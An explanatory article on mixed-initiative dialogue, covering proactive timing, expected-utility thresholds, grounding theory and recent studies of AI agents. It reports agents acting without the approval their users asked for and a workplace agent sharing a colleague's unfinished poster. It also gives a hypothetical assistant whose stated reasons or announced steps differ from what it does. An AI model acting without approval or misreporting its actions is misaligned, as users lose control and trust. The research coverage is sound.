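# Mixed-initiative dialogue and how AI agents communicate their intent to people

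## What are mixed-initiative dialogue and stated intent?

Mixed-initiative dialogue is conversation between a person and a computer system in which either may open a topic, ask a question, make a proposal or interrupt. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and human-computer interaction have worked on it since about 1970, first in teaching programs and later in planning tools, office software and robots. Such a system can act before anyone tells it to, so the people around it need a way to know what it is about to do. The usual solution is stated intent, which means the system announces its next step and perhaps its reason.

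An assistant program might read its owner's email and keep her calendar. If a supplier asks on Monday to move Thursday's call to three o'clock, when the owner already has a dental appointment, the assistant has several options. It can stay silent and leave her to find the conflict, ask her which of the two should move, or propose half past four to the supplier and tell her that it has done so.

This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. An agent is a program or robot that chooses actions and carries them out. Whichever side makes a move that the other must respond to has the initiative at that moment. A proactive agent speaks or acts when nobody has just asked it to, as the assistant does if it raises the clash or writes to the supplier. An agent's goal is the outcome it works towards, which here is that the owner misses neither appointment on Thursday. Its plan is the ordered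 or nested set of steps for reaching that goal: find a free slot, write to the supplier, wait for a reply, and change the calendar. Its intent is what it is set to do next, together with the goal that step serves. Using the word "intent" for a machine does not imply that it has inner experience.

Common ground is what the partners have mutually established and can rely on. Having two copies of the same fact is not enough. If the assistant's note that the call has moved to half past four lands in a folder the owner never opens, the new time is in the calendar but she cannot act on it, and the assistant is wrong to assume that she will. Partners establish common ground through grounding, in which one side presents something and checks that it has arrived, and the other acknowledges it. The owner might reply that half past four is fine provided the call ends by five, and the assistant might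 repeat the limit back to her. They could do this in text, in speech or through a coloured block on the calendar. Each of these channels is a modality, and robots add gesture, movement and touch.

### From a geography tutor to levels of initiative

Jiang and Arkin (2015) trace the first known use of "mixed-initiative" to a 1970 paper by Jaime Carbonell of the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman. Carbonell's program, SCHOLAR, quizzed school students on the geography of South America. In Naval Research Reviews (1971), Carbonell contrasted it with the frame-based teaching programs of the day, in which a teacher typed in every question, the right answer, the wrong answers to expect and the branch to follow after each. The student had "little or no initiative", and the program had none because it could only replay what the teacher had entered.

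SCHOLAR stored its subject as a semantic network, a web of facts and concepts in which each unit can point to others. The program could use this one network to compose a question, work out the correct answer, and answer questions from the student that no teacher had foreseen. Carbonell therefore defined a mixed-initiative dialogue as one in which "questions may be initiated by either side and answered by the other".

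In a sample session dated 30 April 1970, SCHOLAR introduced itself, asked the student's name, and had him complete a sentence about where Paraguay is by choosing from four options. The student ended each turn with an asterisk and a carriage return. Students could ask questions in full sentences, but Carbonell limited their answers to numbers, single items and lists, because the hard part was judging whether a free sentence counted as a correct answer. The program could detect misspellings and indicate when it had not understood, which is a basic form of grounding. It could not handle "how" and "why" questions, and Carbonell knew of no program that handled them properly. The first mixed-initiative system could therefore take the lead in a conversation but could not tell a student why it had done so.

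By the late 1990s, the same issue had become a dispute about office software. Some wanted intelligent agents that would sense what users needed and do it for them, while others wanted better tools for users to handle objects and information directly and make the decisions themselves. *Mixed-initiative interaction* (Allen, Guinn and Horvitz, 1999) offered a middle way in three short essays. In the introduction, Marti Hearst described a flexible strategy in which human and computer each contribute what they are best suited to at the most appropriate time. Hearst's example was AIDE, a statistics assistant that suggested next steps in exploring a dataset and also took direction from the user.

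James Allen's essay classified the forms of mixed-initiative dialogue, Curry Guinn's covered how to evaluate such systems, and Eric Horvitz's dealt with uncertainty. In the same year, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) presented LookOut, a scheduling assistant that weighs the expected benefit of stepping in against the drawbacks. Allen's definition of mixed initiative went a little further than Hearst's. In the most general case, as Jiang and Arkin quote it, the agents' roles aren't fixed in advance, and the agents negotiate them as they work. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving*, Ferguson and Allen (2005) later built on this idea with planning systems in which goals could come from either the user or the machine.

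Allen also distinguished four levels of initiative, which *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) sets out as follows. The calendar illustrations are added.

- **Unsolicited reporting.** An agent notifies others of critical information as it arises. The assistant mentions the clash and leaves the matter there.
- **Subdialogue initiation.** An agent opens a short side conversation to clear something up. Told to "move the call to next Thursday", the assistant asks which Thursday its owner means.
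- **Fixed subtask initiative.** An agent leads on a task that someone has defined beforehand, asking whatever it needs to, and initiative returns to the user when the task is complete. The owner has delegated rescheduling, and the assistant runs the whole exchange with the supplier.
- **Negotiated mixed initiative.** The parties work out between them who leads. The assistant offers to deal with the supplier if the owner will ring the dentist.

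Researchers still use the terms for these levels, but the field never settled on one definition. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation* notes that even who holds the initiative at a given point can be contentious, and it concentrates on unsolicited reporting by the human. For example, a caller who gives a travel date before the booking system asks for one briefly takes the initiative.

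Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, objected more fundamentally to thinking in levels at all. They thought Allen's scheme was influenced by a ten-level scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew from a 1978 study of remotely operated underwater robots. In the simplified version that most people cite, a computer at level 5 acts if the human approves, and at level 7 it acts and then always informs the human. At level 8 it informs the human only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. The scale thus treats autonomy and communication as a single quantity, so a more autonomous computer tells the human less.

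Johnson and colleagues doubted that such steps form an ordered scale. A machine that only lists options may hold the power if it has filtered the list and the person cannot see what it left out, even though it looks less powerful than a machine that chooses an option. The calendar assistant does this when it offers half past four and does not mention a free hour on Friday. Whether starting an action matters more than telling someone about it also depends on the action and the information. Johnson and colleagues wanted designers to look at how the partners depend on one another. They drew attention to remarks that a task does not strictly require, such as a teammate's warning to watch your step or word that he is running late. They suggested from their own observations that this kind of support separates great teams from good ones.

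### What the 2019 roadmap asked for

Twenty years after the three essays, the Computing Community Consortium and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sponsored a research agenda for the United States, *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019). It made "meaningful interaction" one of three priorities, along with integrated intelligence and self-aware learning. The chapter on interaction is also online in the *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* of the Computing Research Association, the consortium's parent body.

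Voice assistants in 2019 handled short commands and questions, and mostly waited for the user to speak first. The contributors wanted agents that open conversations with relevant information, ask questions and work to keep a person's trust. They wanted speech combined with hand gestures and facial expressions, partly because several channels are more robust than one, and partly so that people with disabilities or non-standard dialects could use the systems. They also wanted agents to model a person's affective state, meaning their current emotion, mood or stress, and to explain themselves. People already trusted AI for low-stakes tasks such as recommending music, but not for tasks such as medical diagnosis.

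In one of the chapter's examples, which is directly about intent, a search-and-rescue robot has agreed to meet its human partner at a certain place but finds the way blocked by debris. It has to tell the partner that they need a new meeting point, in terms that fit what the partner believes about the situation. In another example, the question "what are you doing?" calls for a different answer to an employer than to a co-worker.

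The roadmap sets milestones for each area at five, ten and fifteen years, with a stretch goal for 2040. The milestones below concern dialogue and trust. Calendar years are counted from the roadmap's release in August 2019.

| Area | 5 years (2024) | 10 years (2029) | 15 years (2034) | Goal for 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined channels | In specific domains, dialogue systems model common ground and shared intentions about the physical surroundings | Systems remember experiences they have shared with a person over the long term | Systems produce signals in several modalities to reach a shared communication goal | Natural communication in many modalities, on open as well as set tasks |
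| Natural interaction | Long dialogue on one topic | Long, personalised dialogue on one topic, using context | Agents change topic, return to earlier dialogues and track participants' intentions | Long, meaningful, personalised conversation |
| Mental states | Persuasive arguments that draw on shared experiences and goals | Human-machine teams regularly tackle hard problems; agents build shared mental models with words and nonverbal signals | Agents act as long-term teammates, both reactive and proactive, and negotiate plans in natural language | Mixed-initiative interaction and joint planning with several human and AI teammates |
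| Emotions | Agents reason about the emotional effect of their actions | Agents predict emotions after as little as 30 seconds of observation | Agents anticipate how team events, personal history or context will affect someone | Agents reason about the emotional side of a wide range of real and fictional situations |
| Explanation | Concise explanations of algorithms, recommendations and independent actions | Agents compare options by confidence, risk and uncertainty; explanations measurably raise trust | An untrained person can understand a new system from explanations of how it works | Partners understand systems well enough to build trust over decades, even as the systems learn |
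| User control | Users can correct undesirable behaviour | Agents convey uncertainty and let users intervene | Agents tell users about significant changes in their own behaviour | Users in high-risk settings trust agents to convey uncertainty and allow intervention |
| Manipulation | Agents follow ethical guidelines when they knowingly persuade | Agents notify users of persuasion that runs against their preferences | Agents detect and control malicious persuasion | Users control their agents' persuasion, and agents protect them from manipulation by others |

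General-purpose chat assistants can already hold long, personalised conversations, change the subject and return to an earlier topic, milestones the contributors had expected in 2034. They will also give a fluent reason for almost anything they have done.

The milestones on explanation are harder to score because their wording doesn't require the reasons to be correct. The measurable item is a rise in trust, which is an odd measure because CRA reports in the same chapter that the length of an explanation alone can significantly affect whether people believe an AI system. An agent that gave long, confident and wrong explanations might pass. The chapter's treatment of persuasion has a similar tension. The 2024 milestone for mental states is the ability to generate persuasive arguments, which CRA wants tailored to the individual user, while a separate set of milestones aims to protect users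 from persuasion.

### Three questions that people run together

"The agent communicates its intent" can mean that the agent states an intention, that the person understands the statement, or that the statement is true. Designers and evaluators often show only one of these but write as if they had shown all three. The calendar assistant can fail at each of these separately.

Suppose the agent moves the dental appointment without telling anyone. This is a failure of disclosure, which an observer can detect from a record of what the agent did and what it displayed. An agent's transparency level is how much it discloses, which may include its present state (a clash on Thursday), its reasoning (the supplier is easier to move than the dentist), or its forecast (a reply by tomorrow, probably a yes).

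Now suppose both appointments are at three and the assistant announces, "I'll move your three o'clock." The owner thinks it means the call, but the assistant moves the dentist, and on Thursday she arrives at the surgery to find it empty. The assistant did exactly what it said it would, so only a test of the owner's understanding, such as asking her beforehand what she expects to happen, would have exposed the problem. When an agent communicates by moving, the corresponding property is legibility, which is how quickly and correctly an observer can infer the agent's goal from its behaviour. The rescue robot is legible if its partner can tell from its first few metres which meeting point it is now heading for.

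Finally, the assistant may say clearly that it will ask the supplier for half past four, and then ask for five. The owner understands the message, but it is false. Two properties matter here, plan adherence and faithfulness, and they need different evidence. Plan adherence is the degree to which an agent carries out the steps it announced, and anyone who has both the announcement and a log of the actions can check it. Faithfulness is whether the reasons an agent states are the ones that determined its action. If the assistant says it moved the call because the owner prefers late afternoons, but it always moves whichever appointment was booked last, the log will look correct even though the explanation is false. Checking faithfulness requires some access to how the agent reached its decision, or experiments that change the supposed reason and test whether the action changes too.

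A false announcement is more dangerous when it is clear, because an owner who understands it will plan her afternoon around it, while one who misreads it may call the supplier to check. High scores for comprehension or trust are therefore poor evidence that people are better off. The outcome that matters to them is appropriate reliance, which means following an agent when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. To do that on Monday, the owner needs an unambiguous announcement before the email goes out, and it has to match what the assistant then does.

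## When should an agent speak without being asked?

An unrequested message takes attention whether or not it helps, so a proactive agent has to judge beforehand whether the message will be worth the interruption. Researchers still start from the rule that Horvitz built in 1999 into LookOut, a system that ran on top of Microsoft Outlook. Each time a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would next want to see the calendar or make an appointment. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment filled in.

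The estimate came from a text classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort texts into categories. Horvitz trained the first version on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. The classifier then kept learning from its user, because LookOut saved an email as another relevant example whenever the user opened the calendar soon after reading it.

Much of the rest of the design made wrong guesses less disruptive. When LookOut couldn't work out a day and time from an email, it displayed the whole week and left the choice to the user. In one mode it spoke through an animated character, which Horvitz wanted to behave like a courteous butler. If the character asked a question and the user was too busy to answer, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It stayed longer if LookOut estimated a high probability that the user wanted help, or if the microphone picked up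 a "hmmm".

### Four outcomes and a threshold

The user either wants the service or doesn't, and the agent either acts or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each one a utility from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. The table shows invented utilities for a case where the calendar assistant has read an email that might be a meeting request, with a third row for asking the user.

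| What the assistant does | Owner wants a meeting scheduled | Owner doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Does nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Asks first | 0.85 | 0.7 |

Let p be the probability, given the wording of the email, that the owner wants the meeting. The expected utility of an option is the average of its two utilities, weighted by how probable each case is:

- Acting: 1.0 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p
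- Doing nothing: 0.4 × p + 0.9 × (1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.5p

The value of acting rises with p, and the value of doing nothing falls. The two values are equal when 0.2 + 0.8p = 0.9 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.7 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.54. Horvitz calls this point p*. The assistant should act when p is above p* and leave the email alone when p is below it.

In that fraction, 0.7 is the utility the owner loses from an unwanted action (0.9 − 0.2), and 0.6 is the utility she loses from a missed opportunity (1.0 − 0.4). In general, p* is the loss from an unwanted action divided by the sum of the two losses. A designer therefore needs only the ratio of the two losses, not all four utilities. The threshold is 0.5 if the losses are equal, and 0.9 if an unwanted action is nine times as bad as a missed opportunity.

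Asking has an expected utility of 0.85 × p + 0.7 × (1 − p), or 0.7 + 0.15p. This changes little with p, because a question is never as good as the right action or as bad as the wrong one. The assistant now stays silent when p is below 0.31, asks when it is between 0.31 and 0.77, and acts without asking when it is above 0.77. Asking helps most at 0.54, the threshold without the option to ask, where acting and doing nothing are both worth 0.63 and asking is worth 0.78.

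The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz gives the example of a user who is deep in another task, for whom an unwanted window is worse than usual. If the utility of a wrong action drops from 0.2 to 0, the assistant needs a probability of 0.82 before it acts without asking. The threshold for asking stays at 0.31, because it depends only on the utilities of asking and staying silent. When the user is in a hurry, a missed opportunity is worse. If its utility falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the assistant should start asking at 0.24 instead of 0.31.

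Asking has a downside too, and agents that check everything with their users ignore it. Suppose the owner is in the middle of a presentation, which lowers the value of a question on her screen by 0.15 whether or not she wants the meeting. The range in which asking is best then disappears. All three options tie at 0.54, and everywhere else either silence or action is better.

LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Timing was handled separately. Horvitz logged how long several people read an email before opening the calendar, and found that the delay grew with the email's length along an S-shaped curve. LookOut waited about that long before making its offer. Horvitz also mentioned a more general solution, in which the utilities change from moment to moment. That would suit most agents better, because they could often speak two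 minutes later instead, and the basic rule only compares speaking now with staying silent.

### Why the terms are hard to estimate

Deciding when to speak was easier for LookOut than it is for a general assistant. LookOut served one user, looked for one kind of goal, and could detect afterwards whether the user had opened the calendar. A general assistant has to estimate p for goals that nobody listed in advance, and it rarely finds out what would have happened if it had stayed silent.

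The harm done by an interruption is just as hard to estimate. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) reviews research showing that people take longer, make more mistakes and feel more annoyed and anxious when interrupted during a task than between tasks. The harm also depends on how hard the task is to put down and pick up again, on what the message is about, and on the person. An assistant that can detect only that its user is typing can't distinguish someone in the middle of a difficult paragraph from someone signing off.

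Tao An's survey *When Should the Agent Speak?* (2026) states that an agent should intervene if and only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected cost of interrupting. An found that the two groups of researchers who could estimate those quantities have hardly cited each other. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers on interruption worked out the cost rigorously but had no capable agents. Since 2024, researchers have had capable agents but have treated the different costs separately. Some penalise false alarms, and others count mental load, social offence or computing time. An found no work that combines them.

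An thinks the main obstacle is evaluation. Health apps can learn when to send a prompt by varying the timing at random and measuring a validated short-term outcome, such as whether the person goes for a walk. A general assistant has no agreed outcome of this kind, so developers have nothing reliable to train it on.

### Chat agents speak too early

One way round this is to ask the people in a conversation when they would have welcomed a message. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test, PITCH, that does this. Its 89 participants chatted by text in groups of two to four for 15 to 25 minutes, either discussing a research topic or planning a trip or event. They then reread the conversation and wrote factual messages that could have helped, such as hotel prices or evidence for a claim. For each message, every member of the group marked the best turn to insert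 it after and the earliest and latest acceptable turns, or said that it shouldn't appear. This produced 384 messages and 1,091 judgments from 35 conversations.

Participants agreed more often on which turns were acceptable than on which was best. For 77% of messages, at least one turn was acceptable to everyone who had placed the message, but they all chose the same best turn for only 30%. Some messages had two good places far apart. For example, one group could have used a snack suggestion when food first came up, and again when the topic returned much later. A fair test therefore has to accept a range of moments. *FLUID* (2026), which deals with agents that guide people through tasks, similarly uses a window that opens at the first sign of need and closes when the help would no longer be useful. A remark's credit depends on where in the window it falls.

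Wang and colleagues gave the 384 messages to 15 AI models in 28 configurations. In the realistic condition, a model read the conversation one turn at a time and decided at each turn whether to post the message, and its first yes was final. In an easier condition it could see five turns ahead, and in the easiest it saw the whole conversation before choosing. The researchers also had 56 outsiders do the realistic version.

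| Who chose the moment | Matched someone's best turn | Fell within someone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, whole conversation visible | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Models, five turns ahead visible | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Outsiders, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

Almost all the live errors came from posting too early. In 46.4% of cases, models posted before any participant's acceptable range had opened, and in only 1.0% did they post after every range had closed. On average, they posted 27% of the way through a conversation, while the participants' own choices averaged 49%.

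Wang and colleagues used a separate model to classify 4,349 traces of the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. When models decided to post, 92.8% of their justifications were that the message fitted the current topic, and only 0.14% considered waiting for a better moment. If the traces are a fair guide, the models mostly judged whether a message was relevant, which is easier than judging whether to post it at that moment, as they had been asked to do.

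Repetition probably makes this worse, because a model that has to decide at every turn has many chances to post too early. If it wrongly decides to post on 3% of turns and the acceptable range opens after twenty turns, it has a 46% chance of posting too soon. The outsiders also had to decide at every turn, and they posted early 39.7% of the time. An agent that reconsiders every few seconds therefore needs a stricter threshold than one that decides once per email, as LookOut does.

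PITCH is weaker evidence that models are worse at this than people. The outsiders' score is based on 192 placements, so its margin of error is roughly six percentage points either way, and the best model configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, scored 32.8%. It also provides little evidence about when to stay silent, because the participants had written the messages to be useful and only 44 of the 1,091 judgments were that a message shouldn't appear.

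One approach is to separate the decision about when to speak from the decision about what to say. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) describes a system with two models. A timing model continuously monitors the situation and decides whether to intervene, while a response model uses the same observations to select whom to address and what to do. The system also tracks replies in progress so that it doesn't start a new one each time it reconsiders whether to intervene.

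### Waiting costs less than silence

Hamid and colleagues tested delaying or withholding announcements to passengers in a simulated self-driving car. Their 41 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and sat in the front passenger seat. At different times they watched the road, did a counting task on a phone with regular breaks, or watched media on the phone without breaks. One version of the car's voice announced every event as it happened. A selective version announced events immediately, after about 20 seconds, or not at all, depending on the event and what the passenger was doing. The researchers fixed these choices in advance, so the study tests the policy and not an agent's ability to apply it.

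Passengers rated each event on scales from 1 to 7. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the voice that always spoke, and the second is for the selective voice.

| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective voice | Interruption | Usefulness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68 / 1.49 | 4.71 / 2.39 | 4.66 / 4.46 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90 / 1.63 | 3.85 / 2.51 | 4.37 / 4.61 |
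| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Immediate | 1.90 / 2.46 | 5.88 / 5.93 | 6.05 / 6.07 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Delayed | 4.02 / 2.56 | 3.98 / 4.22 | 4.17 / 5.20 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Watching media | Delayed | 4.34 / 2.51 | 5.10 / 4.78 | 4.05 / 5.00 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching media | Silent | 4.39 / 2.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 | 3.68 / 5.20 |

Averaged over all six events, passengers rated the selective voice as much less interrupting (2.14 against 3.71) and somewhat more appropriate (5.09 against 4.50), but less useful (3.71 against 4.51). It was rated less useful overall only because of the three events in which it stayed silent. Delayed messages felt less like interruptions than immediate ones, and the two didn't differ significantly in rated usefulness. When information can wait 20 seconds, delaying it looks like the better choice.

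Silence also deprived passengers of evidence that the car had noticed an event, a loss that Horvitz's table doesn't count. One passenger said that announcing the emergency vehicle "confirms that the car noticed the event too". When the car said nothing about a pedestrian, passengers had to guess whether it had seen the person and judged a comment unnecessary, or hadn't seen anyone. An agent's silence is informative only to someone who already believes that it is paying attention, and passengers who already trusted automated vehicles minded the silence less. The more they had trusted such vehicles beforehand, the more they favoured the selective voice on appropriateness (a correlation of 0.79).

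The results for the emergency vehicle show how noisy such ratings are. Both voices said the same thing at the same moment, yet passengers rated the selective one as slightly more interrupting, and the difference was statistically significant. All the participants were between 19 and 30, and none had to act on what they heard.

Some help can wait overnight. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) asked 30 students and professionals to judge written scenarios in which an agent offers unrequested work. Participants accepted correct work 26.7% of the time when it competed with what they were doing. They accepted work done overnight 97.8% of the time, even though it needed correcting in the morning. When the immediate option would have taken only ten minutes to review and delayed nothing else, they still preferred the overnight version 64.4% of the time.

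Current agents seldom make that choice themselves. Oh, Do and colleagues also ran 23 combinations of models and agent software through simulated weeks of tasks. They scored how often each did urgent work first and postponed competing tasks. With written reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 5 averaged 51.7%, and every other model scored below 20%.

### Interrupting out loud

A person can ignore a chat message until later, but speech takes up time that everyone in the conversation shares. A speaking agent has to decide whether to interrupt and how to respond when interrupted. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 speech models that can listen and talk at the same time. Its benchmark has 4,691 short situations, just over half of them from recordings of real conversations, and covers eight actions, including waiting, taking a turn, stopping when interrupted and interrupting.

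The four commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, GPT-Realtime-2.1, Grok Voice and Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime, stopped talking every time a user interrupted them. When the situation called for them to interrupt, for example because of a danger at home or on the road, they did so between 0% and 8.8% of the time. The open-source model Moshi interrupted in 67.5% of such cases, but it never went on to say what the situation required.

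These speech models had the opposite fault to the chat models in PITCH, and the difference probably comes as much from the tests as from the models. PITCH gave each model a useful message and asked at every turn whether to post it. DuplexAct did not prompt the models, so they had to detect when something needed saying. Training also matters, since Dong and colleagues found that models did well mainly on actions they had been specifically trained to perform. The best score for brief listening noises such as "mm-hm" was 31.0%, from a model trained specifically to make them, while no commercial model exceeded 3.8%.

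Oh, Hiraki and colleagues (2026), in *Jarvis*, narrowed the task until an agent could do it well. Jarvis joins a meeting about a document that it has already processed, and it speaks up on its own only when the group needs a fact from the document or gets one wrong. It decides in several steps:

1. After each turn, a language model checks whether anyone has misstated or is missing something that the document can settle.
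2. A second check looks for signs that the group has already corrected itself.
3. If the problem comes up on two turns and nobody has fixed it, Jarvis drafts a correction. It discards any draft that it can't tie to a sentence in the document.
4. It waits for two seconds of silence before speaking, and stops if someone talks over it for half a second.

In steps 2 and 3, Jarvis waits to see whether the speakers correct themselves, rather than relying on a single estimate as Horvitz did. Each turn that passes without a correction makes it more likely that the group needs help. On 180 artificial conversations with planted problems, Jarvis responded to 90.6% of unanswered questions and 76.9% of false claims. When the speakers had already sorted out the problem themselves, it stayed silent about 97% of the time. When the researchers removed the waiting and the check for self-correction, in 80%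 of cases Jarvis spoke before the speakers had corrected themselves.

The researchers then put Jarvis into 14 Zoom meetings with 23 people, who discussed a research paper while a member of the research team slipped in false statements. Jarvis decided to intervene 164 times, in 85% of cases within two turns of the problem. All but one of these interventions were correct or partly correct. Nearly all of Jarvis's failures were problems it didn't speak up about. It acted on 52 of the 84 planted errors, and participants caught another 10 first.

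In part of each meeting, Jarvis raised a virtual hand and waited for permission to speak. This is a less disruptive form of Horvitz's option of asking, since people can keep talking while the hand is raised. Participants rated it less intrusive, although they always tried it second, so practice may explain some of the difference. Jarvis waited a median of 6.5 seconds for permission and at most 133 seconds, and nine interventions expired because nobody called on it within a minute. Ten participants preferred the raised hand, five preferred direct speech, and eight said it depended.

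### Five months in the team chat

Each of these tests took an hour or two of a participant's time, but an agent in an office is there every day, among colleagues who have histories, ranks and private jokes. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied what happened when Google gave such an agent, called Team Agent, to more than 20 of its teams. Team Agent could read a team's chats and shared documents, file software bugs, schedule meetings and send people private messages without being asked. It produced more than 11,000 responses over five months. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams in June and July 2026.

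Similar products are already on sale. Qadri and colleagues give Claude Tag, Grok Bot and Slackbot as examples of AI "teammates" for companies' shared workspaces. People can also run personal agents on their own computers with open-source software such as OpenClaw.

Some interviewees valued Team Agent's initiative. One had posted a design document in the team chat, but everyone overlooked it. A month later, a technical lead asked the agent for a good design document. The agent shared that one, and the team approved it. In a channel with 1,500 members, the agent persuaded two people who were dominating the conversation to move to a side thread.

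The failures mostly involved information that was on topic. One employee was working on a poster that wasn't ready to show. When a colleague asked in the chat how it was going, the employee replied that it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted a link to the poster, which it had found in the team's folder. The colleague may well have wanted to see it, so a rule based only on the colleague's wishes would have favoured posting the link, but doing so harmed the employee. Horvitz's four utilities are those of a single user, and in a group a message can benefit one person and harm another.

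When somebody in another team made a sarcastic joke in the chat, Team Agent took it literally and sent a private message objecting to the language and the mood. One interviewee said they now felt they had to be positive all the time in case the agent complained. Another suspected that their team was using the chat less.

Other mistakes created extra work for people. Team Agent treated every file in a folder as current, so it flagged differences between old and new drafts as errors. A group of developers lost time one morning going through a stack of these comments. The agent also tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, and it offered to set up meetings between colleagues who were happily debating in the chat, who then had to turn down a meeting with each other that neither had wanted.

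Team Agent caused an unexpected problem just by reacting to a request for help. People assumed that someone was dealing with the request and stopped offering, so the person who needed help got none. So a needless message not only takes time to read but can also change how people treat the next one. Hospital software has the same problem when staff learn to dismiss its alerts.

Several interviewees wanted the agent to earn the right to act without being asked. They compared it with a new colleague, who gets easy tasks first and more freedom after doing them well. Team Agent had all its abilities from the start. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," one of them said. Some teams imposed a probation period and kept the agent to low-stakes tasks in internal chats. Team Agent could send private messages only to people on an approved list, but one interviewee couldn't recall anyone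 on the team agreeing to receive them.

The interviews can't show how common any of this was, because the researchers deliberately chose people with a range of opinions. The agent's developers also co-wrote the paper, although they saw only anonymised quotes and findings. But the scenario study by Oh, Do and colleagues gives a reason to limit an agent's freedom at first. Its participants read week-long logs in which an agent sometimes acted without the approval its user had asked for, and rated their trust on a five-point scale. Even though every task had turned out correctly, an unapproved action after good behaviour lowered trust by 1.86 points on average, and a return to good behaviour restored only 1.27. An agent that starts with too much freedom could therefore take a long time to regain its user's trust.

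*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 teams of undergraduates who worked with an AI teammate, Alex Ivy, in short weekly sessions over five weeks. The analysis included 48 students. A separate program monitored each team's chat and prompted Alex to speak when, for instance, the group was agreeing too fast or someone had gone quiet. Alex challenged the students' ideas in nine teams. In the other eight, it encouraged quieter members and was not allowed to propose solutions.

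Students rated the encouraging version of Alex as less helpful in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader". Yet those teams' ratings of how well they worked together started below the other teams' and ended above them. The encouragement may have gradually helped. Nixon and colleagues also consider whether the students bonded over their irritation with Alex, and the teams that found it least helpful did improve the most. Every team had some version of Alex, so the study can't show whether they would have done better without it.

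The helpfulness ratings are also relevant to An's question of what to train an agent on. Students' trust in AI before the course didn't predict how helpful they found Alex, but they tended to rate it higher in sessions where it wrote more. If developers trained a proactive agent on ratings like these, it could learn to talk more, whether or not that helped its teams work better.

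## How do a person and an agent agree on a plan by talking?

An agent can speak at the right moment and still end up with a different plan from its partner's. *Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) gives an example in which one agent tells another to schedule a meeting for "2 PM". The other replies "Confirmed", and both carry on, wrongly assuming they are in the same time zone. Both heard correctly, but they skipped grounding. The theory of grounding comes from psychologists who studied how people talk to each other.

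### Understood well enough for the purpose

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, begin by comparing conversation to a piano duet, a joint action in which both players need the same piece of music and have to keep time with each other. Uttering a sentence only presents it to the listener. The sentence enters common ground when the listener gives evidence of having understood it and the speaker registers that evidence.

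Clark and Brennan describe a recorded conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. Barbara seems to have understood the first part of the question but not the end. On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had not yet managed to ask his question when he first uttered it.

Understanding is never perfect, so people stop clarifying when both believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. Clark and Brennan call this the grounding criterion. It is stricter for a telephone number than for gossip. People also look for positive evidence of understanding, rather than settling for a lack of complaints. A nod or an "uh huh" counts, but a fitting response, such as an answer to a question, is usually better evidence because a listener who has misunderstood will often respond wrongly.

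When the exact words matter, people repeat them. Callers to British directory enquiries read back the number the operator gives them more than 70% of the time. Listeners who are unsure which person or thing the speaker means offer another description. For example, someone who hears about "that young gentleman from the park" asks whether that is Joe Wright. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) proposes a model in which the partners repair, expand or replace a description until they both accept one.

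Repeating "2 PM" would therefore not have saved the meeting, because both agents had the words right. Describing the same moment in a second way, by giving the hour in another city, would have exposed the difference.

### The 2 PM meeting, twice

Suppose the calendar assistant's owner is in New York for the week, but her calendar is still set to London time, which is five hours ahead. She asks the assistant to schedule a call with her London supplier for 2 PM on Thursday, and it replies "Confirmed".

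Her request alone adds nothing to common ground, because she has no evidence that the assistant received it. The reply establishes that there will be a call on Thursday at a time they both call 2 PM. She means New York time and the assistant has booked London time, but neither has reason to suspect a problem. On Thursday the supplier calls at 9 AM New York time, five hours before she expects it.

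The table follows the same request when the assistant grounds it.

| Move | What the partners have established |
|---|---|
| The owner asks for a call at 2 PM on Thursday | Nothing yet |
| The assistant asks whether she means 2 PM in London, which is 9 AM in New York | She can see that it has the right call and day, but it doesn't yet know that she has read the question |
| She answers that she means 2 PM in New York | Both know the call and the day, and that "2 PM" was ambiguous |
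| The assistant says it will ask the supplier for 7 PM London time | She can see that it has understood the hour |
| She realises that 7 PM is too late for the supplier and suggests noon in New York | Both understood the first proposal, and she has withdrawn it |
| The assistant says it will offer noon in New York, 5 PM in London, and she asks it to attach the price list | The hour in both cities, and the assistant's next step |

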